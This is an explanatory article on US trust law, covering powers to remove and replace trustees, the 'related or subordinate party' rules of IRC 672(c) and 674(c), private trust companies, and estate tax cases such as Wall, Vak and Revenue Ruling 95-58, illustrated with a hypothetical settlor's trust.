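# Independence requirements for those who can remove and replace trustees

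## What a power to remove and replace trustees is

A trust is an arrangement in which a trustee owns and manages property for the benefit of a beneficiary, who receives what the trustee pays out. The settlor (the "grantor" in US tax law) creates the trust and puts property into it. A removal power is the power to dismiss the trustee and appoint a successor. Lawyers often write one into a family trust because the trust can last for decades, and a trustee who suited the family at the start may not suit it later.

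Whoever can dismiss a trustee can also pressure the trustee, so a settlor who has formally given property away may keep directing it through a trustee who could lose the job. Tax authorities, creditors and courts therefore care who holds a removal power and whom the holder may appoint. The same question arises for the people, institutions and AI systems that oversee AI, when someone with a stake in the outcome can dismiss the overseer and choose a replacement.

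### The people in a trust

Suppose Ruth, a business owner, puts $5 million of investments into a trust for her adult daughter Nina and, after Nina's death, for Nina's children. A bank is the trustee. Orr, the family's longtime lawyer, is the trust protector, a person who is not a trustee but holds powers over the trust. The trust instrument, the document that creates the trust, sets out what each of them may do.

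Ruth's trust is irrevocable, which means that she cannot cancel it and take the property back. A settlor who can revoke has little need of a removal power. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the Uniform Law Commission's model statute for the states, she has exclusive control of the beneficiaries' rights while she has mental capacity, according to the official comments that the Kansas Judicial Council reprinted. When a trust is irrevocable, the trustee is accountable to the beneficiaries alone, and only they can sue for a breach of duty, as Judge Nims of the US Tax Court explained in *Estate of Wall* (1993). A removal power may therefore be the only control Ruth still has over the trust.

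The bank also decides whether to pay Nina anything, when and how much. The trustee in *Estate of Wall* could likewise spend both the income and the underlying property on the settlor's daughter "in its sole discretion". This discretion makes a removal power valuable. If the instrument told the bank to pay Nina all the income every January and nothing else, the bank would have few payment decisions for anyone to influence.

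The legal definition of a settlor covers more than the person who signs the trust document. Under the Uniform Directed Trust Act, whose text appears in the Colorado Bar Association's *Proposed Additions to Conforming Changes for UDTA* (2018), anyone who contributes property to a trust is a settlor of the portion that comes from that contribution, unless someone else can revoke or withdraw that portion. If Nina added her own savings to the trust, she would be a settlor too.

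### Where a removal power comes from

The power to remove a trustee without giving reasons, called removal at will, normally comes from the trust instrument. Helen Wall, the settlor in *Estate of Wall*, set up three trusts in Wisconsin in 1979 with a bank as trustee. In her daughter's trust, either Mrs Wall or the daughter could remove the bank on written notice and appoint another. In the two trusts for her granddaughters, only Mrs Wall could replace it. A protector can also hold this power. Greenleaf Trust, a Michigan trust company, points out that the protector need not give reasons or identify facts before using it.

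Settlors can also grant a narrower removal power. Greenleaf Trust notes that the removal provisions in Michigan's trust code are defaults, so a settlor may instead allow removal only for cause, limit the circumstances in which beneficiaries can act, or specify what kind of person may become the successor trustee.

Under the Uniform Trust Code, a removed trustee keeps a trustee's duties, and the powers needed to protect the trust property, until a successor receives the property. The removed trustee must hand it over without delay. A sample clause from the law firm Alper Law delays the removal itself until a qualified successor has accepted in writing, which prevents a gap between trustees. If the trust instrument provides no way of choosing a successor, section 704 of the Code lets the qualified beneficiaries (roughly, those who could receive something now and those next in line) choose one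 by unanimous agreement. If they fail to agree, the court chooses. Section 704 does not require the person they choose to be independent of anyone.

Without a removal clause, a family usually has to go to court and show cause, although some states also let the settlor and all the beneficiaries remove a trustee by agreement. Section 706 of the Code allows a settlor, a cotrustee or a beneficiary to ask for removal, and a court may also act on its own initiative. Giving this right to the settlor of an irrevocable trust was a departure from the common law, and it carries no right to annual reports or other information. The court may remove a trustee on four grounds:

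- a serious breach of trust;
- a failure of cotrustees to cooperate that substantially impairs the running of the trust;
- unfitness, unwillingness or persistent failure to run the trust effectively, if removal best serves the beneficiaries;
- a substantial change of circumstances, or a request from all the qualified beneficiaries, if removal best serves all the beneficiaries, is consistent with the trust's material purposes, and a suitable replacement is available.

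The Utah Legislature's *Removal of trustee* (2025) has the same grounds but lets only qualified beneficiaries, rather than any beneficiary, bring the request.

These grounds are fairly generous as written, but judges are reluctant to remove trustees. The official comments allow that a run of small breaches can add up to a serious one, and that investment results consistently worse than those of comparable trusts can amount to persistent failure. In *Removal of Trustees*, a talk for the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel (ACTEC) Foundation, the Oklahoma trust lawyer Jim Milton cited a 1993 Massachusetts decision that reserved removal for the most serious and permanent failings. In 1986 a Massachusetts court left a trustee in place despite a failure to investigate a forgery charge and some partiality towards one beneficiary. Hostility between trustee and beneficiary is often not enough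 for removal, partly because a careful trustee will naturally annoy beneficiaries by refusing their requests.

Respect for the settlor's choice explains much of this. Wyoming's Supreme Court held in 2016 that removing a trustee whom the settlor personally appointed requires an enhanced showing. Milton also described a trend towards requiring "clear and convincing" evidence, a heavier burden than the usual civil standard of more likely than not, and warned that a judge may still refuse removal after the beneficiary has met it. In Jersey, a major offshore trust centre, the Royal Court similarly will not remove a trustee merely because of hostility, but will take hostility into account where the administration of the trust suffers or may suffer, according to Walkers' *Out with the old and in with the new* (2025).

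### Why families want one

Most reasons a family wants a new trustee are hard to fit into the grounds on which a judge can remove one. For example, the bank may be slow to return calls, its fees may be high for a trust of that size, or the officer who knew the family may have retired. In a Pennsylvania case that McAndrews Law (2023) described, a petitioner argued that the bank had committed a serious breach of trust because it had changed its personnel and would now make distributions only on request and with documentation. Under Pennsylvania's statute, a merger or other corporate reorganisation of the trustee is not in itself a substantial change of circumstances. In another decision, a Pennsylvania court read the same statute expansively, so a beneficiary would have trouble predicting the result of a suit. The law firm K&L Gates expected that decision to encourage more attempts to replace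 institutional trustees.

A removal clause avoids all that. Nims thought Mrs Wall probably had in mind ordinary events that involve no misconduct, such as a beneficiary moving too far away to deal with the trust department in person, or the bank merging with an out-of-state bank that ran its trust business differently.

There is also an economic argument for the power. Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, analysed the trust as a split between the trustee, who makes the decisions, and the beneficiaries, who bear the gains and losses. Agency costs are what the beneficiaries lose through that split, including what they spend guarding against such losses. A shareholder who dislikes a company's management can sell the shares, but a beneficiary like Nina usually cannot sell her place in a discretionary trust. The prospect of dismissal still gives the bank a reason to look after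 her, and may lead it to improve poor service without anyone using the power.

### The pressure on a good trustee

The same prospect also puts pressure on a bank that is doing its job. Suppose Ruth holds the removal power. Nina asks the trust to pay for a nursing degree, which the bank considers a sensible use of the money. Ruth, who wants Nina in the family business, calls the trust officer, says she would be disappointed to see the payment go through, and mentions that another bank has been in touch. The bank now has a financial reason to refuse, even though Ruth has not exercised her power.

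American judges have disagreed about how seriously to take this. In *Corning v. Commissioner* (1955), an income tax case, the Tax Court thought that a trustee whom the settlor could remove without cause "would probably accede to the grantor's wishes", and that the settlor would probably replace one that did not. Nims, who decided *Estate of Wall* for the estate, quoted that passage and replied that a trustee violates its duty to the beneficiaries if it does for the settlor what it would not otherwise do, or agrees before its appointment how it will use its discretion. He would not infer such a secret agreement without evidence.

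The duty may not protect Nina well, even though it is binding and a large bank has a reputation to protect and regulators to satisfy. A trustee with broad discretion can defend many different decisions, so Nina would struggle to prove that the bank would have paid for the degree if Ruth had not called. When Ruth pushes for something that favours Nina, such as having the bank buy her a house, Nina has no reason to sue. The loss falls on Nina's children, who may be too young to know about it.

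A particular trust's history may not help much either. Mrs Wall never tried to remove her bank in the eight years between creating the trusts and her death, but that would be true whether she left the bank to make its own decisions or the bank always went along with her. The stipulated facts contain no sign of pressure, which supports the first explanation but does not prove it. In *Corning* the court considered the question beside the point, because for tax purposes it looked at whether the power existed, not whether it was used.

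Lawyers distinguish legal control, which rests on an enforceable right, usually in the trust instrument, from practical control, which comes from influence, dependence or the threat of dismissal. A removal power gives its holder legal control over who the trustee is. It is harder to determine whether the power also gives practical control over what the trustee does, and much of the law on independence is meant to address that question.

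People other than the settlor can also put pressure on trustees. If Nina held the power, she could press them for larger payments to herself at her children's expense. If Orr held it, he might follow Ruth's wishes, because most of his income comes from her business.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of "independent" trustees tend to conflate three questions: who holds the removal power, whom the holder may appoint, and what makes an appointee independent, and of whom. A trust can have a strict rule on one and no rule on another.

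The settlor, a beneficiary, a protector or a committee may hold the power. According to Citi (2024), a settlor may keep for life the power to replace the trustee with an independent one, and the family has to consider whether someone else, perhaps a protector, should hold it afterwards. Borchers Law's *Removing and Replacing a Trustee* is more cautious and advises that the holder should sometimes be independent of the settlor, particularly where the trust is meant to protect assets from creditors or taxes.

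The holder's duties to the beneficiaries vary by jurisdiction. In Jersey, the holder must use the power for a proper purpose and in the beneficiaries' best interests, according to Walkers. In the United States, *Making Directed Trusts Work* (Morley and Sitkoff, 2018) explains that the Uniform Directed Trust Act imposes a trustee's duties on anyone who holds a trustee's powers, whatever the instrument calls that person. If Orr directed the trust's investments, he would owe the duties of a trustee in a similar position. But the Act excludes the power to appoint or remove a trustee, and Utah's current statute keeps that exclusion (Utah Legislature, 2025). A protector who can only appoint and remove trustees therefore falls outside the Act, and his duties depend on the instrument and the rest of the state's law.

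The trust instrument may leave the holder free to choose a successor or limit the choice. Kiplinger's *How to Replace a Corporate Trustee (and Make Other Trust Changes)* suggests checking whether the replacement for a corporate trustee must also be corporate. The daughter's trust in *Estate of Wall* required a successor to be a corporation qualified to do trust business and "completely independent from the Grantor". The Alper Law form also allows only banks and trust companies, but its other restrictions concern the beneficiaries, who may not appoint a relative, an employee, or a company in which they or their family own an interest.

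The two clauses protect against different people, so calling a trust company "independent" means little without saying whom it is independent of. Under the wording in *Estate of Wall*, Nina could appoint a trust company that she partly owned, provided it had no connection with Ruth. The Alper form would stop her, but it would still let her appoint a trust company that got most of its business from Ruth's firm, because a customer is neither an owner nor a relative.

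The main US tax rule, Revenue Ruling 95-58, concerns the successor trustee. Ruth may hold the removal power herself as long as she can appoint only a successor who is not "related or subordinate" to her, as defined in section 672(c) of the Internal Revenue Code. If she gives the power to Orr instead, the ruling does not require Orr to be independent of her.

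## Who counts as a related or subordinate party

The phrase "related or subordinate" comes from the income tax rules for trusts, which determine when a settlor who has given property away must still pay tax on the income from it. Section 672(c) of the Internal Revenue Code defines the phrase with a closed list of relatives, employees and companies. Anyone on the list is related or subordinate to Ruth unless they have a large enough stake of their own in the trust. Someone who isn't on the list doesn't count, however much influence Ruth has over them in practice.

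### Where the list came from

The rules grew out of *Helvering v. Clifford*, a US Supreme Court case from 1940. A husband had declared himself trustee of some of his own securities for five years, with the income going to his wife and the securities returning to him at the end. The Court taxed him on the income because he was still the owner in substance. It relied on the facts as a whole and treated no single one as decisive, so lower courts had to weigh each settlor's control case by case.

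The Treasury tried to bring order to those cases with detailed regulations in the 1940s, and Congress put a revised version into the Internal Revenue Code of 1954. Under the last sentence of section 671, the government can no longer tax Ruth on the trust's income solely because of her "dominion and control" over the trust; one of the specific rules must apply to her. A fixed list suits that approach because a lawyer drafting a trust can check a candidate against it in minutes.

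### People with something to lose

Section 672(c) covers only a "nonadverse party", which section 672(b) defines as anyone who is not an adverse party. Under section 672(a), an adverse party is someone with a substantial beneficial interest in the trust that would be harmed by using, or not using, a power they hold over the trust. A general power of appointment over the trust property, meaning a power to direct the property to oneself, one's estate or one's creditors, counts as a beneficial interest.

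The distinction makes sense because a person who would lose money by doing what Ruth wants has a reason to refuse. Suppose Nina becomes a cotrustee with a say over payments to her children. Each payment leaves less in the trust for her, so she is adverse with respect to that power and is not related or subordinate, even though she is Ruth's daughter. If Ruth instead made her trustee of a separate trust for a nephew, in which Nina had no interest, Nina would be nonadverse and therefore related or subordinate.

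Section 672(a) sets no percentage for a "substantial" interest. A relative who would inherit only if several other people died first is harder to classify than Nina.

### Relatives

The list includes the settlor's father, mother, brothers, sisters and issue. "Issue" means descendants of every generation, so Nina's children would also count if they became trustees as adults.

A spouse is on the list only while living with the settlor. This limit matters less now because Congress later added stricter rules for spouses. Since 1986, section 672(e) has treated a settlor as holding certain powers that belong to the settlor's spouse, and in 1988 Congress removed the condition that the couple live together. If Ruth's husband moved out, he would no longer be on the section 672(c) list. But until a court granted a divorce or legal separation, section 674(c), the income tax rule on independent trustees,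 would still treat him as if he were Ruth.

### Employees and companies

The list includes Ruth's own employees, such as a housekeeper or personal assistant. It also includes any company in which the stock held by Ruth and the trust is "significant from the viewpoint of voting control", and all of that company's employees, whatever their rank. The two holdings are added together, so if Ruth kept 15% of her company's votes and put another 40% into the trust, the combined 55% would control the company.

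Section 672(c) sets no threshold for "significant". By contrast, section 2036(b)(2), an estate tax rule, treats a company as controlled if the person who transferred its stock has at least 20% of the votes.

If the settlor is an executive of a company but holds no significant stake in it, the list includes only subordinate employees from that company. If Ruth were the finance director of a hospital company, her assistant would be on the list, but the chief executive she reports to would not.

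### Who is missing

The list leaves out many of the people a settlor would naturally turn to, including friends, nieces, nephews, cousins, aunts, uncles, in-laws, stepchildren and unmarried partners. It also leaves out outside lawyers and accountants, no matter how much of their income comes from the settlor. Orr is therefore not related or subordinate to Ruth, although he depends on her business. If her company hired him as its general counsel, he would be on the list, even though he would be doing much the same work for her.

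The table sorts eleven candidates for Ruth's trust, assuming that she is chief executive of her company and owns most of its shares.

| Candidate | Related or subordinate to Ruth? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her husband, living with her | Yes | Spouse; section 674(c) also treats him as Ruth |
| Her husband, living apart with no court decree | No | Section 674(c) still treats him as Ruth |
| Her brother or sister | Yes | Sibling |
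| Nina, deciding on payments to Nina's children | No | Adverse, because the payments reduce what is left for her |
| Nina's husband | No | In-laws are not on the list |
| Her niece | No | Siblings are on the list, but their children are not |
| Her oldest friend | No | Friends are not on the list |
| Her company's finance director | Yes | Employee of a company she controls |
| Orr, her outside lawyer | No | An adviser, not an employee |
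| The bank, with Ruth as a customer | No | She has no significant stake in it |
| A trust company that she owns | Yes | Her voting stock is significant |

The list is a crude guide to who would do what Ruth wants. It includes a sister who has argued with Ruth for forty years but not a friend who owes Ruth money. The argument for the list is practical, since an auditor can check a birth certificate or a payroll but would struggle to measure a friendship.

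### The presumption of subservience

Some of the income tax rules apply only to related or subordinate parties who are also subservient. A subservient trustee uses a power, or declines to use it, as the settlor wishes. Section 672(c) presumes that everyone on the list is subservient, but a taxpayer can rebut the presumption by a preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard.

Suppose Ruth wants to show that her brother, a trustee, is not subservient. The presumption concerns how he uses his powers as trustee, so a record of his decisions would help her more than a history of family quarrels. Useful evidence would include an email in which he refused her request and explained why, or a decision to pay for Nina's nursing degree over Ruth's objection. The Treasury regulation reprinted in FindLaw's *Related or subordinate party* repeats the presumption but gives no example of evidence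 that would rebut it. A brother who has just become trustee has no record, so a lawyer setting up a trust would be wise to treat everyone on the list as subservient and keep the rebuttal for a later dispute.

The presumption originally applied to section 674, on who benefits from a trust, and section 675, on administrative powers. In 1996 Congress extended it to section 672(f), which deals with foreign settlors. This extension can help some families, because a foreign settlor who can take the property back with the consent of a subservient relative may remain its owner for US tax purposes.

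The Code has no matching presumption for people off the list. Section 674(c) counts only trustees who are related or subordinate and also subservient, so on its wording, Ruth's friend would not count even if proved to do whatever Ruth asked. A federal court read the section less literally when it applied it to the Wyly brothers' trusts. Revenue Ruling 95-58 uses the list without the test of subservience, so the brother would fall outside that ruling even if he were proved independent.

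### Counting trustees under section 674(c)

Under the broad rule that opens Section 674, as reprinted by FindLaw, the settlor owns any part of a trust for income tax purposes if she or a nonadverse party can decide who benefits from it without an adverse party's consent. On its own, this rule would cover Ruth's trust even with the bank in charge, because the bank is nonadverse if it has no beneficial interest, as is the case here. Ruth would have a grantor trust and pay tax on its income every year, including income that went to Nina. Some settlors want that result because paying the tax themselves leaves more money in the trust, but the others need an exception to the rule.

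Several exceptions do not depend on who the trustee is related to. If the instrument let the trustees pay only for Nina's health and education, Ruth's brother and sister could serve alone, because a "reasonably definite" standard would limit their choices. Section 674(c) is for trustees with wider discretion over payments of income or principal. It has four main conditions:

- The trustees can use the power without anyone else's approval or consent.
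- Neither the settlor nor the settlor's spouse is a trustee.
- No more than half of the trustees are related or subordinate parties who are subservient to the settlor.
- Nobody can add beneficiaries, except to provide for children born or adopted later.

In an example from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) regulations, a settlor's three adult sons share the income of a trust, and an independent trustee decides without restriction how much each receives every year. The settlor does not pay the tax. The condition about consent could cause problems for a family with an active protector, though. If Orr had to approve each payment, the trustees would no longer hold the power alone, and the trust would fall outside the wording of section 674(c) even if every trustee were independent.

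A panel passes if no more than half of its trustees are both on the list and subservient. Suppose Ruth replaces the bank with a panel made up of her sister and a friend. The sister is on the list and nobody has rebutted the presumption that she is subservient, so she counts toward the limit. The friend does not, so the panel passes with exactly half.

Now suppose the panel is Ruth's sister, her brother and the bank. Both siblings count, so *s* = 2 and *n* = 3. Two-thirds is more than half, so Ruth pays tax on the trust's income. If she can prove that her brother is not subservient, *s* drops to 1 and the panel passes. Adding the friend as a fourth trustee would also work, since two out of four is not more than half, and Ruth would not have to prove anything about her brother.

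The rule is based on a count of trustees, regardless of how they vote. If the sister and the friend must agree on every payment, the sister can block any payment Ruth dislikes, but the panel still satisfies the rule.

### When the settlor can replace the trustees

A removal power complicates the count of related or subordinate trustees, because a panel that meets the limit now could exceed it after one replacement. Under Treasury Regulation 1.674(d)-2, the result therefore depends on what the settlor could do with the power, even if she never uses it. If Ruth could remove an independent trustee and appoint anyone, including herself, the trust would not qualify under section 674(c).

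A removal power does no harm if using it could never disqualify the trust. The IRS gives the example of a settlor who may dismiss an independent trustee only if another independent trustee takes over. If Ruth's trustees are her sister and her friend, and she can replace the friend only with another independent trustee, one of the two trustees will still be related or subordinate. If she can choose her brother, both could be, so the trust fails from the start.

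The drafter also has to consider successive replacements. With the friend and the bank as trustees, Ruth could replace the friend with her brother and the panel would still pass, because only one of the two trustees would be related to her. If she then replaced the bank with her sister, the panel would fail. A safe clause either requires every successor to be independent or limits the panel as a whole.

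Under the regulation, a power that applies only in limited circumstances, such as a trustee's death, resignation or breach of duty, does not count against the trust in a tax year when those circumstances do not arise. Giving the removal power to Ruth's husband would not avoid the regulation, because section 672(e) treats Ruth as holding his powers. The regulation does not mention a removal power held by a protector such as Orr.

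It also does not limit how often Ruth can replace the trustee. She could dismiss one independent bank after another until she found one that suited her, and each bank would know she could do this.

### Family trust companies

Some very rich families set up their own company, usually called a private or family trust company, to act as trustee. Weller (2024), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Private Trust Companies*, explained that these companies appeal to families because relatives can sit on the board and the investment committee, and because the family no longer has to worry about a trustee dying or a bank merging. Weller works for a firm that provides services to such companies.

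If Ruth owned the company, her voting stock would put it on the list of related or subordinate parties in section 672(c). The trust would then fail section 674(c), because its only trustee would be on that list. Families avoid this by dividing up the company's decisions so that people independent of the shareholders control payments.

In letter ruling 200523003, the IRS (2005) accepted one such design, concluding that the company was not related or subordinate to the settlor. The settlor owned all the nonvoting shares, and a trust he had created owned all the voting shares. He could not be a director, and no more than half of the three to five directors could be related or subordinate to him. A distribution committee of one to three directors made every discretionary payment decision. Its members could not be settlors, beneficiaries or their spouses, or be related or subordinate to any settlor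 or current beneficiary. These limits on committee members go further than section 672(c), which covers only ties to the settlor.

The IRS (2005) reached the same conclusion in letter ruling 200531004, where the board needed just one independent director but only independent directors could sit on the distribution committee. In both companies the board appointed the committee members, who served at its discretion. In the second company, four of five directors could be relatives. They could not sit on the committee themselves, but they could replace an independent member with another independent director, so the committee members were in much the same position as a bank that Ruth can replace.

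Each letter applies only to the taxpayer who asked for it, and section 6110(k)(3) of the Code bars anyone from citing it as precedent. The IRS's *Notice 2008-63* (2008) contained a proposed ruling that would have applied more generally and was less strict about who could sit on the distribution committee. According to the law firm Kozusko Harris Duncan's *IRS Proposes Ruling on Private Trust Companies* (2008), relatives could take part in payment decisions if the company adopted certain restrictions. Members had to stay out of decisions about any trust that they or their spouses had created or could benefit from, or whose beneficiary they had a duty to support. Relatives could not agree to do each other favours. Where state law did not already protect these restrictions, only an amendment committee with a majority of outsiders could change them.

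With those safeguards, the IRS would have ignored the family's voting stock, even if one relative owned all of it, and tested each committee member entitled to act for a particular trust as if that member were an individual trustee. In the notice's example, a parent and two of the three children sit on the committee. When it considers a trust that the parent created for the third child, the parent must step aside. The two remaining members are both the settlor's children, so both count as related or subordinate, and the parent pays tax on the trust's income unless another exception applies or someone rebuts the presumption for at least one of them. Adding two outsiders would satisfy the test, because only two of the four members would then be related or subordinate. The outsiders could not be employees of the trust company, because the parent is one of its officers and its employees would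 count as subordinate to the parent.

Aucutt, a past president of ACTEC, objected that a ruling tied to such detailed facts leaves families guessing which facts matter. With so much money at stake, hardly anyone would risk departing from those facts, so a private trust company could be treated more harshly than an individual trustee, an outcome the IRS had said it wanted to avoid.

The IRS does not appear to have issued the final ruling. ACTEC's *Treasury-IRS Priority Guidance Plan*, published some time after the proposal, still listed the ruling as planned guidance. According to ACTEC's *2025-2026 Treasury-IRS Priority Guidance Plan* (2025), it was not among the twelve gift, estate and trust projects for 2024–25, and the only estate tax project for 2025–26 concerned the size of the tax exemption. Practitioners use the proposal anyway. Weller based his advice about distribution committees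 on it and traced the idea of an amendment committee to the same notice.

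## When a removal power is taxed as control of the trust

Section 674(c) determines who pays tax on a trust's income each year. A removal power can also raise the federal estate tax, which applies to the wealth a person leaves at death. Ruth gave the trust property away years ago, but under two sections of the Code it can still be taxed as part of her estate if she kept certain powers over it.

### Powers that bring a gift back into the estate

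Section 2036(a)(2) applies if Ruth gave property away but kept, for the rest of her life, the right to decide who would enjoy it or its income. Section 2038(a)(1) applies if, when she died, she could still change who enjoyed the property by altering, amending, revoking or terminating the gift. The sections overlap, but section 2038 is wider in some respects. It applies no matter when or how Ruth acquired the power, and it covers a power she gave up in the last three years of her life.

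A settlor does not avoid estate tax by sharing the power with other people or by holding it as a trustee. In *United States v. O'Malley* (1966), the settlor was one of three trustees who could either pay out the income or add it to the trust property. The Supreme Court included the income they had added in his estate.

The bank has this kind of power over Ruth's trust, so if she were the trustee herself, the trust would count in her estate. If she had an unrestricted power to dismiss the bank at any time and appoint herself, the estate tax regulations would treat her as having the bank's powers, even if she never used the removal power. As with the income tax, a definite standard for payments, such as Nina's health and education, would avoid the problem.

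Suppose Ruth dies in 2026. The trust has grown from $5 million to $8 million, and she owns another $14 million herself. She reported the original $5 million as a gift but paid no gift tax, because the exemption covered it. The exemption, which a person can use for lifetime gifts or at death, is $15 million for 2026, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill*. It was $13.99 million in 2025, as Bowditch's *Big Increase in 2026 Federal Estate Exemption* (2025) notes. The rate above the exemption is 40%. Leaving aside deductions, state taxes and the annual gift exclusion, her estate tax would be:

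| | Trust outside her estate | Trust inside her estate |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's own property | $14 million | $14 million |
| Amount counted for the trust | $5 million (the original gift) | $8 million (its value at her death) |
| Total | $19 million | $22 million |
| Total above the exemption | $4 million | $7 million |
| Tax at 40% | $1.6 million | $2.8 million |

The removal power would cost the family $1.2 million, which is 40% of the trust's growth. The original gift counts toward the estate tax with or without the power, so the cost would be small if Ruth died soon after creating the trust and much larger if she lived thirty more years and the investments did well. If her property and the trust together came to less than $15 million, there would be no federal estate tax either way. Counting the trust in her estate could then help the family, because the investments' tax basis would usually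 reset to their value at her death, reducing capital gains tax when the trustee sold them.

### The IRS's position before 1995

The regulations cover a settlor who can appoint herself trustee. Ruth can appoint only someone else, and the IRS and the courts disagreed for almost twenty years about whether that mattered.

The IRS began with a weaker power in *Rev. Rul. 77-182* (1977), which concerned a settlor who could name a new corporate trustee only if the old one resigned or a court removed it. The IRS left the trust out of the settlor's estate because this power did not amount to a power to remove the trustee. A settlor in that position cannot threaten to remove a trustee who turns down a request.

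In *Rev. Rul. 79-353* (1979), the IRS considered a trust created in 1972 whose settlor could replace the corporate trustee with another corporate trustee at any time, without cause, but could not serve personally. The trustee had unlimited discretion to pay income and principal to the settlor's adult children. When the settlor died in 1977, the original trustee was still in office and had never paid out any principal. The IRS still included the whole trust in the settlor's estate, reasoning that a power to replace the trustee at will was equivalent to having the trustee's powers.

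The IRS relied mainly on *Corning v. Commissioner* (1955), an income tax case in which Judge Rice thought that a trustee removable without cause would probably do what the settlor wanted. Warren Corning had created a trust for his family with a trust company as trustee. After his father died in 1946, the company could change who benefited, and Corning could replace the company whenever he liked.

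Rice accepted that a corporate trustee with established investment policies might resist a settlor's investment ideas. He thought resistance was less likely over payments to the family, because a father is better placed than a trust company to decide how to divide money among his wife and children. Corning could also find out in advance whether a new trustee would follow his directions.

A trust officer has professional reasons to argue with Ruth about a bad investment, but far fewer grounds to object when she says that Nina should not have the money this year. But Rice had no evidence of how the company had actually behaved, because the parties had agreed the facts in advance. They agreed that at the end of 1946 the company had given up its power to pay out income until 1962. Corning argued that this left neither him nor the company in control of who benefited. Rice disagreed, because the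 company could still choose who would eventually receive the accumulated income. He did not consider whether the company had made the change to help Corning with his taxes.

In *Central National Bank v. Commissioner* (1944), an appeals court had already reached a different result for a settlor who could replace his trustee with any other trust company in Cleveland. The court reasoned that this power would not compel the trustee to follow the settlor's investment advice. Rice acknowledged that this result was contrary to his own. The IRS had therefore based its 1979 ruling on an income tax case that conflicted with an earlier appeals court decision.

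The ruling was also hard on families who already had irrevocable trusts, because they could not easily change the terms. In Revenue Ruling 81-51 (1981), the IRS exempted property that a settlor had transferred before October 29, 1979, the day it published the earlier ruling, if the trust was already irrevocable.

### Vak: relatives in office, outsiders as successors

The first appeals court to reject the IRS's argument did so in a gift tax case. Under the gift tax regulations, a gift is incomplete while the giver can still take the property back or change who benefits. A removal power therefore raises much the same question for gift tax as for estate tax, but at the time of the gift.

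In 1981 Joseph Vak put 2,757 shares in his family's farming company into an irrevocable trust. He could remove any trustee at any time, with or without cause, but each successor had to be someone not related or subordinate to him under section 672(c). The condition did not apply to the sitting trustees, who were his son and daughter-in-law.

Vak initially held all 100 of the trust's certificates, each representing a 1% share. He gave 50 to his grandchildren the same day and another 23 to family members a year later. The trustees could pay income and principal to any certificate holder, including Vak. The IRS argued that his removal power gave him complete control, so he could have had the trustees return everything to him. It therefore considered the gift wholly incomplete until he lost the power in 1985, when a Nebraska court amended the trust at the request of his son and guardian.

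Hansen (1992), in *Estate of Joseph A. Vak v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, rejected for the Eighth Circuit the IRS's claim that Vak could install trustees who would "do his bidding", because he could appoint only independent ones. The court held that the gifts of the first 73 certificates were complete when he made them, and that the gift of the other 27 was complete in November 1985, when his son transferred them.

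Hansen considered the people Vak could appoint, not the relatives already serving. This makes sense if the only question is what the removal power added. If the son refused a request, Vak could replace him with an outsider, who would probably be harder to influence. The son may still have done what his father wanted, out of affection or to keep his position, but only the second motive relates to the removal power. Hansen also declined to consider section 674 because the parties had not discussed it, so *Vak* does not settle whether a similar trust would pass the income tax rules.

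### Wall: the right and the influence

A year later the Tax Court considered the 1979 ruling. Helen Wall, whose three trusts and unused removal power were described earlier, had died in October 1987. The IRS claimed another $44,948 in estate tax because she could have replaced the bank with another independent trust company. Her executor had already counted the $101,015 of gifts to the trusts when calculating the tax, so the dispute was over whether to add the trusts themselves to her estate.

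Nims began with the IRS's own authorities. He agreed that a settlor who can appoint herself trustee holds the trustee's powers, but he called it a "quantum leap" for the 1979 ruling to extend the result of such cases to a settlor who could not appoint herself. In *Van Beuren v. McLoughlin* (1958), one of the ruling's two main authorities, an appeals court had called the power to replace a trustee potent even without self-appointment. That remark was not necessary to the decision, because the settlor in that case could appoint herself. The other, *Corning*, was an income tax case under law that Congress had since replaced, and the later regulation on removing trustees cast "substantial doubt" on it even as an income tax precedent.

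He then gave two reasons why Mrs Wall's power was not taxable. One came from *United States v. Byrum* (1972). Byrum had put shares in three companies into a trust and kept the right to vote them. With his own shares, this gave him at least 71% of the votes in each company. He could also veto sales by the trustee and replace it with another corporate trustee. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had not kept a "right" to decide who enjoyed the trust's income. A right in section 2036(a)(2) means "an ascertainable and legally enforceable power", and the companies' minority shareholders, together with legal and business limits on dividends, restricted what he could do with his votes. Congress later changed the result for voting shares by adding section 2036(b), but it did not change this definition of a right.

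Mrs Wall could enforce her right to change the bank, but no court would have ordered the bank to obey her wishes about whether to pay her daughter. Any influence she had would have come from the threat to move the trusts elsewhere, and Nims thought that was speculation by the IRS.

The other reason was the trustee's duty of loyalty to the beneficiaries, which the bank would have broken by simply doing what Mrs Wall wanted. Neither side had briefed Nims on Wisconsin law, so he assumed that the state followed the nearly universal rule.

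The argument from loyalty depends on banks doing their duty even when a breach would be hard to prove, but the argument from *Byrum* would hold even if most trustees gave in, as Rice expected. One can therefore accept Rice's prediction about trustees and still think that Nims decided *Wall* correctly, because the question in that case was what the estate tax reaches.

The definition of a right could also protect settlors with broader powers than Mrs Wall's. If Ruth could appoint her brother but not herself, she would still have no enforceable right to tell him what to do. Nims did not have to decide a case like Ruth's because Mrs Wall could appoint only independent corporate trustees. He discussed *Estate of Beckwith* (1970), in which the settlor could replace the trustees with anyone but himself and had close business ties with them. The Tax Court refused to infer an understanding between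 the settlor and the trustees, but those trustees had much less discretion than Mrs Wall's bank.

### What Ruling 95-58 protects

The IRS changed its position in August 1995. *Rev. Rul. 95-58* (1995) cited *Wall* and *Vak*, revoked the 1979 and 1981 rulings, and modified the 1977 one. It held that even if the settlor in the 1977 ruling had been able to remove the trustee and appoint an individual or corporate successor, the settlor would not have kept the trustee's discretionary control over income, provided the successor was not related or subordinate to the settlor under section 672(c).

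Ruth can therefore dismiss the bank without giving a reason. She has a wider choice of successor than Mrs Wall had, because the ruling allows individuals as well as companies, so she could appoint a friend or Orr.

The holding refers only to "trust income" because the trustee in the 1977 ruling had discretion over income but not principal. The headnote in the IRS's *Revenue Rule 95-58* (1995) covers discretion over the property as a whole, and the IRS has repeated that broader wording in letter rulings since. The narrower wording probably poses little risk to a settlor.

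The ruling's summary of *Vak* is imprecise. According to the IRS, the Eighth Circuit held that Vak's gift was complete when he created the trust and transferred the assets to it. Hansen had rejected that claim because Vak held all the certificates at first and could have kept them. The gift became complete only as he gave up the certificates. The difference does not affect the rule on removal powers, but a lawyer who knew *Vak* only from the ruling could misdate a gift.

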